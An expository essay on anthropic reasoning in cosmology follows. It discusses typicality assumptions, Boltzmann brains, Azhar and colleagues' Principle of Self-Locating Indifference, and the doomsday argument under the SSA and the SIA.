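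Srednicki and Hartle's priors don't supply such a restriction, because they assign probabilities to $T$ and $\xi$ independently. If a theory and mediocrity each have nonzero prior probability, so does their combination. The prior for $\xi$ would have to depend on the theory to forbid mediocrity for one theory and allow it for another. Friederich also thinks that $\xi$ should depend on the theory, but because the observers we could be differ from theory to theory.

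In a 2016 summary, Azhar writes that his result matters most when mediocrity is "not a viable partner" for a theory. His example is a theory in which most observers are Boltzmann brains, which form randomly and have false memories. Even if assuming mediocrity gives our existing data the highest likelihood under such a theory, it also implies that we are probably Boltzmann brains. Azhar would rather give up mediocrity than the theory.

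Srednicki and Hartle do this by confining $\xi$ to times near a big bang. In their example, the universe begins with a big bang and eventually enters an endless accelerating expansion, during which infinitely many brains form. Nearly all of them form very long after the big bang, so if $\xi$ is zero except near the big bang, we are almost certainly ordinary observers. Srednicki and Hartle admit that we don't know this and treat it as an assumption, which gains support when our observations turn out to be orderly.

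The red and blue model can't represent this case, because it has no later observation to separate brains from ordinary observers. If it had one, a restricted $\xi$ could outperform mediocrity even with the theory held fixed. But this support would be fragile, because once we have made the observation it becomes part of our data, and some brains will have false memories of having made it. So an observer can't appeal to her record of successful predictions without assuming that her memories are accurate.

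### What a free choice of ξ allows

In 2026, Azhar and colleagues reject this use of $\xi$ because it could rescue almost any theory. Suppose a physicist wants her theory to predict a cosmic background temperature of 5 degrees, with everything else as we observe it. In a large enough universe, this probably happens somewhere. If she chooses a $\xi$ that places us there, her theory predicts 5 degrees. In the same way, if a theory implies that hardly anyone gets our data, a suitable $\xi$ can still make our data nearly certain, as long as someone gets them.

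Srednicki and Hartle could defend their approach by giving contrived distributions a low prior. Distance from the big bang is at least a physical difference that can be specified without mentioning the result to be predicted. If the places with a reading of 5 degrees have nothing else in common, a $\xi$ that singles them out deserves very little credence. Azhar used equal priors in 2015, so this defence was not available to him. Even his version of mediocrity is open to the same objection, since it gives red a likelihood of 0.999 in the 100-domain example by placing us among the 10% who see it. The 2026 paper avoids this by fixing the reference class according to what an observer believes *before* she makes the measurement.

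Azhar and colleagues also deny that the difference between brains and ordinary observers can justify a non-uniform $\xi$. A physicist can tell from the theory which observers are brains, but she doesn't know which kind she is, so she has no reason to favour either. They dispute Srednicki and Hartle's claim that a uniform $\xi$ would leave us unable to make predictions. A brain's experiences are in principle as predictable as anything else in physics, and the prediction is that its surroundings will almost always dissolve.

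They would drop theories dominated by Boltzmann brains, but not because the data refute them. Suppose that on theory $T_1$ everyone with our beliefs is an ordinary observer, while on $T_2$ only a fraction $q=10^{-20}$ are, and that we start with equal confidence in both. With a uniform $\xi$, the probabilities are:

| | We are ordinary observers | We are Boltzmann brains |
|---|---|---|
| $T_1$ is true | 0.5 | 0 |
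| $T_2$ is true | $5\times10^{-21}$ | almost exactly 0.5 |

$T_2$ is still as probable as $T_1$. But if $T_2$ is true, we are almost certainly brains whose memories and reasoning come from random arrangements of atoms, and we can't do science. There is then no point in working on $T_2$, even though it might be true. Carroll likewise argues that nobody could be justified in believing such a theory if it were true. Azhar and colleagues see no logically sound way to rule it out.

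This policy would affect mainstream cosmology. The standard model of the universe, with a cosmological constant and a perfectly stable vacuum, predicts endless accelerating expansion and infinitely many brains. Because of this, the physicist Don Page suggested in 2008 that our vacuum may have to decay within billions of years.

The calculation doesn't refute Srednicki and Hartle, though, because it assumes typicality. If $\xi$ is confined to times near the big bang, nearly all of $T_2$'s probability moves to the box in which we are ordinary observers, and $T_2$ becomes a theory worth working on. The objections to their view are the argument that we have no reason to favour the ordinary observers and the worry about where a free choice of $\xi$ would lead.

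Other authors reject the assumption that we should predict our future by counting brains. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) starts from a universal inductive prior, which, roughly, favours patterns that a short computer program could generate. Observers with this prior expect an orderly future and consider themselves ordinary, even if they know that the universe is full of brains. On this view, the number of brains is no reason to reject a theory. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a more radical position, on which you are only your present "self state", rather than an ordinary observer or a brain. You then ask which experiences are likely to follow that state, and you don't need a distribution over locations to answer.

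## Azhar's 2026 defence of typicality, and the doomsday argument

In his papers of 2014 to 2016, Azhar called the principle of mediocrity questionable and proposed to test it against alternatives. In February 2026, he defended it. He and his colleagues distinguish authors who reason as if we were typical from authors who treat typicality as one option on a spectrum. They argue for the first view and put Azhar's earlier papers in the second group, but they don't say what changed his mind.

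### The Principle of Self-Locating Indifference

Their rule applies to one observer at one moment. Her subjective state is everything she then believes about herself and her surroundings, whether true or not. To find out what a theory predicts for her, she imagines a very long list of complete universes, on which each possible universe appears as often as the theory makes it probable. The Principle of Self-Locating Indifference (PSLI) says that she should make predictions as if she were a random draw from all the observers on the list who share her subjective state $S$. If a universe $U$ contains $n(U)$ such observers, and $q$ is true for $n_q(U)$ of them, this gives

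$$P^{(1p)}(q|S)=\frac{\sum_U P(U)\,n_q(U)}{\sum_U P(U)\,n(U)}.$$

Suppose an observer's theory allows two universes. The first has a probability of 1/3 and contains one observer in her state, who is about to have a heart attack. The second has a probability of 2/3 and contains two observers in her state, one of whom is about to have a heart attack. A list of 300 universes drawn with these probabilities would contain about 500 such observers, about 300 of whom would have heart attacks, so she should put her own risk at 60%. Hartle and Hertog's rule, which gives a universe no extra weight for containing more observers, would put it at 67%.

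Defining the class by beliefs answers one part of Azhar's 2014 worry, that nobody can turn "us" into a list of physical conditions. The PSLI needs no such list, and nobody has to decide whether Neanderthals are enough like us to belong. But every person then has her own reference class, which changes from moment to moment and whose members nobody could count. Azhar had also argued that we would still have to ask whether we are typical even among exact copies of ourselves, and the definition doesn't settle that question.

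### Does it matter what works for most observers?

Azhar and colleagues rely on a counting argument, which they illustrate with an example of Vilenkin's. At a conference, 80% of people wear white hats and 20% wear black ones. Nobody can see their own hat, and everyone has to bet £100 on its colour. If they all assume they are typical and bet on white, 80% of them win, while random bets would win only half the time. After 20 conferences, 99.7% of those who always bet on white have made money.

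The paper extends this to a measurement. Observers throughout a universe measure the same quantity, with a standard error of 1% of its true value. Those who accept typicality use their readings as their best estimates, and 95% of these estimates are within 2% of the true value. Others assume that their readings are 10% too high and correct for this, and only a fraction $3.1\times10^{-15}$ of their estimates are that close. This contrast gives less support for typicality than it seems to, because the example stipulates that the readings are right on average, so a 10% correction is bound to make the estimates worse. Srednicki and Hartle also don't recommend such corrections for ordinary experiments.

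Boltzmann brains are a harder case. If one ordinary observer shares her subjective state with $10^{20}$ brains, and they all predict that their surroundings will dissolve, nearly all of them are right, but the ordinary observer is wrong. Nothing she believes sets her apart from the brains, so they also follow any rule she bases on her beliefs. She can still choose to care only about the case in which she is the ordinary observer. The counting argument rules this out by giving every observer's success equal weight, which is reasonable but is already a kind of indifference.

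The paper has a stronger answer to Hartle and Srednicki's complaint that no process picked us at random. Imagine that someone makes five identical clones of a sleeping man, puts them in rooms numbered in order of creation, and gives each clone a second number from 1 to 5 by lot. Only the second number was set by chance, but a clone who wakes up knowing neither can bet equally well on either. Suppose the experiment runs 100 times, with every clone cloned again each time, and each clone always stakes \$1 to win \$10 on a guess. Whether they bet on the room number or the lot number, 99.77% of the clones end up ahead. If the experimenter called the two numbers X and Y, the clones couldn't tell from their records which had been drawn by lot, so probabilities about who one is don't require a physical lottery.

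Don Page had replied to Hartle and Srednicki on other grounds in *Typicality Defended* (2007). He agrees with them that a theory isn't wrong merely because it makes us atypical, but objects that their likelihoods for different observations can add up to more than one. This is because "someone sees red" and "someone sees blue" can both be nearly certain, however rare it is to see red.

### Weighting universes by their observers

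The hat example can't justify the PSLI's extra weight for crowded universes, because everyone at the conference lives in the same universe. Azhar and colleagues therefore give a separate argument. Suppose an observer's theory gives equal probabilities to two universes, one with a million observers in her state and one with a single such observer, and that these observers are numbered arbitrarily in each universe. Azhar and colleagues say that if an outsider tells her she is number 1, she should think the two universes equally probable, because each contains exactly one observer with that number. But if she lives in the crowded universe, she was equally likely to have any of a million numbers. These two judgements are consistent only if the crowded universe was a million times as probable as the other before she learned her number.

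The step about number 1 is disputable. Someone who weights universes only by the theory's own probabilities would say that drawing number 1 is strong evidence for the universe where no other number was possible. Philosophers disagree in the same way about Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with her memory erased in between. The PSLI corresponds to the "thirder" position, that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3.

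Dàvila (2026) argues in *A critical analysis of cosmological typicality and the anthropic principle* that weighting by observers needs its own justification. Dàvila examines Steven Weinberg's prediction of the cosmological constant, using the problems of measure, conditionalization and typicality from Azhar's earlier papers. Weinberg took all values in the narrow range that allows galaxies to be equally probable beforehand, so his prediction depends entirely on how many observers exist for each value. Knowing that we exist doesn't tell us whether to weight by the number of observers or to use an equally consistent rule, which multiplies each value's prior probability only by the probability that at least one observer exists.

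That criticism applies to the PSLI too, since the numbering argument won't persuade anyone who rejects its first step. But the two rules differ only where observers are plentiful. Garisto (2020) points out in *How to Select Observers* that when observers are so rare that a region probably has none, the probability of at least one is nearly the same as the expected number. Dàvila also suspects that life is too rare for the number of observers to be proportional to the number of galaxies. If life is rare enough, Weinberg's choice of rule matters less than his use of galaxies as a proxy.

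### Humans and jovians

Hartle and Srednicki illustrated the danger of assuming typicality with a parable. They compare theory A, on which intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and far outnumber us, with theory B, on which no such beings exist. Suppose there are 1,000 jovians for every human on theory A, and we start with equal confidence in both theories. If we treat ourselves as random intelligent beings in the solar system, the probability that we would be human is 1/1001 on theory A and 1 on theory B. We should then be 99.9% sure that there are no jovians, without having looked for any. Hartle and Srednicki find this absurd. They add that if noticing that one is human were like a random draw, each of them would contribute a factor of 1/1001, but their two observations are obviously not independent.

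Garriga and Vilenkin keep typicality and avoid the conclusion by adopting the self-indication assumption (SIA), which says that one's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. This first makes theory A 1,001 times as probable as B, and learning that we are human then makes the two equally probable again. They call the SIA "somewhat controversial".

Azhar and colleagues reject the SIA. They agree that the conclusion about Jupiter is absurd, but argue that it doesn't follow from the PSLI, because no jovian shares our subjective state. To show when such reasoning does work, they change the story. On theory A, 100 million people lack a "jovian gene" and 100 billion carry it. On theory B, only the 100 million without the gene exist. The gene has no noticeable effects, so nobody knows whether she carries it. A patient catches jovian flu, and her doctor, who strongly favours theory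 A, prescribes a drug that cures carriers but makes everyone else worse. She gets worse, which has a likelihood of 1/1001 on theory A and 1 on theory B. If the doctor was 99% confident in A, he should now be only 9% confident.

This is a convincing case for typicality among people who can't tell themselves apart. It also shows where the 2026 rules differ from the SIA. Theory A contains 1,001 times as many people in the patient's original state, so the SIA would favour A by that factor before she took the drug, and her reaction would only cancel that advantage. Azhar and colleagues weight the possible outcomes of a single theory by their observers, but not rival theories. They therefore strongly favour the theory with fewer people, as in the doomsday argument.

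### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument comes from Brandon Carter, the philosopher John Leslie and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Roughly 100 billion humans have been born so far, so each of us has a birth rank of about 100 billion. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion (a short future) or 200 trillion (a long one), and we start with equal confidence in each. If we apply the SSA to all humans, our rank has a probability of 1 in 200 billion given the short future and 1 in 200 trillion given the long one. Taking our rank into account therefore multiplies the odds of the short future by 1,000, which raises its probability from 50% to 99.9%. The result depends on the starting probability, so someone who began by giving the short future one chance in a million would end at only 0.1%.

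Gott's version of the doomsday argument allows any total number of people, $N$, instead of comparing two fixed totals. In *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, Benétreau-Dupin (2014) presents it by multiplying a prior proportional to $1/N$ by the likelihood of our rank $r$, which is also $1/N$. The resulting probability density is $r/N^2$, so there is a 95% probability that $N$ is less than $20r$, or about 2 trillion people.

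Azhar doesn't discuss doomsday in the 2014 or 2015 papers, but his approach extends to it easily. The standard argument assumes a uniform $\xi$ over all humans. Other choices give other answers:

| Assumption about who we are | Support for the short future | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of all humans | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| Typical of the first 200 billion humans | None | 50% |
| Equal confidence in the two assumptions above | About 2 to 1 | 67% |
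| Typical of observers with our exact data, birth rank included | None | 50% |

The 67% comes from giving equal priors to all four pairs of a total and a $\xi$. Three of the pairs give our rank the same probability, and two of those have a short future. The fourth, a long future in which we are typical of all humans, makes our rank 1,000 times less likely, so it adds almost nothing to the probability of a long future. Even a little doubt about typicality weakens the argument: with only 10% confidence in the restricted $\xi$, the short future has a probability of 91% rather than 99.9%.

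But we would need a reason to think that we are among the first 200 billion, other than already knowing our rank. The long future contains 1,000 blocks of 200 billion people, and if we divide our confidence evenly among them, we get the full shift again. One possible reason, which Garisto suggests, is that only a small fraction of humans would ever ask this question. For instance, nobody could have put it in terms of Bayes's theorem before 1763. Garisto also proves that any non-uniform $\xi$ gives the same results as a uniform one over a suitably rescaled population. So confining $\xi$ to the first 200 billion humans is equivalent to leaving everyone later out of the reference class, and needs the same justification.

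Not every kind of atypicality removes the shift. If we assume that we are among the first tenth of all humans, whatever the total, the short future is impossible, because its first tenth ends at 20 billion, before we were born. Benétreau-Dupin makes a related point about Gott's version, which still yields a forecast, though a different one, if we assume that we come unusually early or late.

Limiting the reference class to observers with our exact data avoids the shift too easily. Once the description of the class includes our birth rank, the rank can't be evidence for anything, just as seeing red provided almost no evidence under Azhar's 2015 version of mediocrity.

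### If both futures happen somewhere

Garisto argues that the doomsday argument depends on whether the two possible futures are mutually exclusive. In a full prison with one block of two cells and one of six, a prisoner who finds that she is in cell 2 should think the blocks equally likely, since each has a cell 2. But if a warden picks a block at random, then picks a prisoner from it at random, and gets the one in cell 2, the small block is three times as likely as the large one. Similarly, if a multiverse contains equal numbers of short-lived and long-lived civilizations, equally many people in each kind have our birth rank, and the shift toward a short-lived civilization disappears. The shift returns if there is only one civilization, whose lifetime is unknown.

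In practice, we wouldn't know what proportion of civilizations are short-lived. If every proportion from none to all is equally probable beforehand, and only one of them is real, Garisto's formula gives a probability of about 86% that our civilization is short-lived. Most of the shift toward a short-lived civilization returns because our low rank is evidence that such civilizations are common.

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, builds a doomsday argument on this effect and claims that it works under both the SSA and the SIA. Simpson considers a population of civilizations of unknown sizes and treats us as random members of the whole. A low birth rank then favours populations in which the average civilization is small. With Simpson's priors, the probability density for our own total again falls as $1/N^2$, which gives a risk of global catastrophe of about 0.2% per year over the coming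 century.

The result holds under the SIA only because Simpson treats the total number of observers as independent of the average size of a civilization, so larger civilizations must be fewer. If we instead fix the number of civilizations, larger ones mean more observers, and the SIA cancels the shift exactly. Simpson also claims that we can confirm our typicality by checking that our blood type or country of birth is common. That is some evidence that we are typical of people alive today, but we can't make the same comparison with people who haven't been born yet.

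### The SSA, the SIA and the 2026 rules

Defenders of the SIA can say that it removes the doomsday shift without an arbitrary choice of reference class. The statistician Radford Neal gets the same result by conditioning on the existence of someone with all of one's memories, which is more probable if more people live. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* recommends Neal's method for the Jupiter case. But in a very large universe, the method has the same weakness as third-person likelihoods.

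The standard objection to the SIA is Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher", who tells physicists not to bother testing two theories because the one with vastly more observers is almost certainly true. Azhar and colleagues add that anyone could make a hypothesis probable by stipulating that it produces a huge number of observers. The SSA avoids this problem and still lets measurements count for or against theories of a very large universe. Its defenders can accept the doomsday shift as a surprising consequence, or avoid it by choosing a narrower reference class, if they can justify the choice.

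Azhar and colleagues mention the doomsday argument only as a topic for later work, but their rules have implications for it. Suppose a single theory gives the short and long futures a 50% probability each, perhaps because the outcome depends on the path of an asteroid. If we ignore our birth rank at first, weighting by observers makes the long future 1,000 times as probable as the short one, and learning our rank then returns each probability to 50%. If our rank is part of our subjective state from the start, each future contains one person in that state, so the probabilities stay at 50%.

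If the short and long futures instead belong to rival theories, the rules don't weight them by number of observers. As long as our birth rank is part of our subjective state, it gives us nothing to update on, so our priors don't change. But the paper also lets us use old evidence by imagining that we don't yet have it and then updating on it as usual. If we do this with our birth rank, starting with equal priors and counting ourselves among all humans, the short future is again 99.9% probable.

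It isn't clear that the paper's procedure lets us go that far. It has us reason from our situation just before the discovery, which widens the class only to observers who share our memories up to that point. Someone who had never seen an estimate of past births would still remember a great deal about her own century, and a person born after trillions more births wouldn't share those memories. The doomsday argument would require her to forget nearly everything that places her in history.

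The distinction between outcomes and theories also causes trouble. A physicist undecided between the two theories could combine them into one that gives each future a 50% probability. Her uncertainty about the future would not change, but the rules would now weight the two futures by their number of observers, so no doomsday shift could arise.
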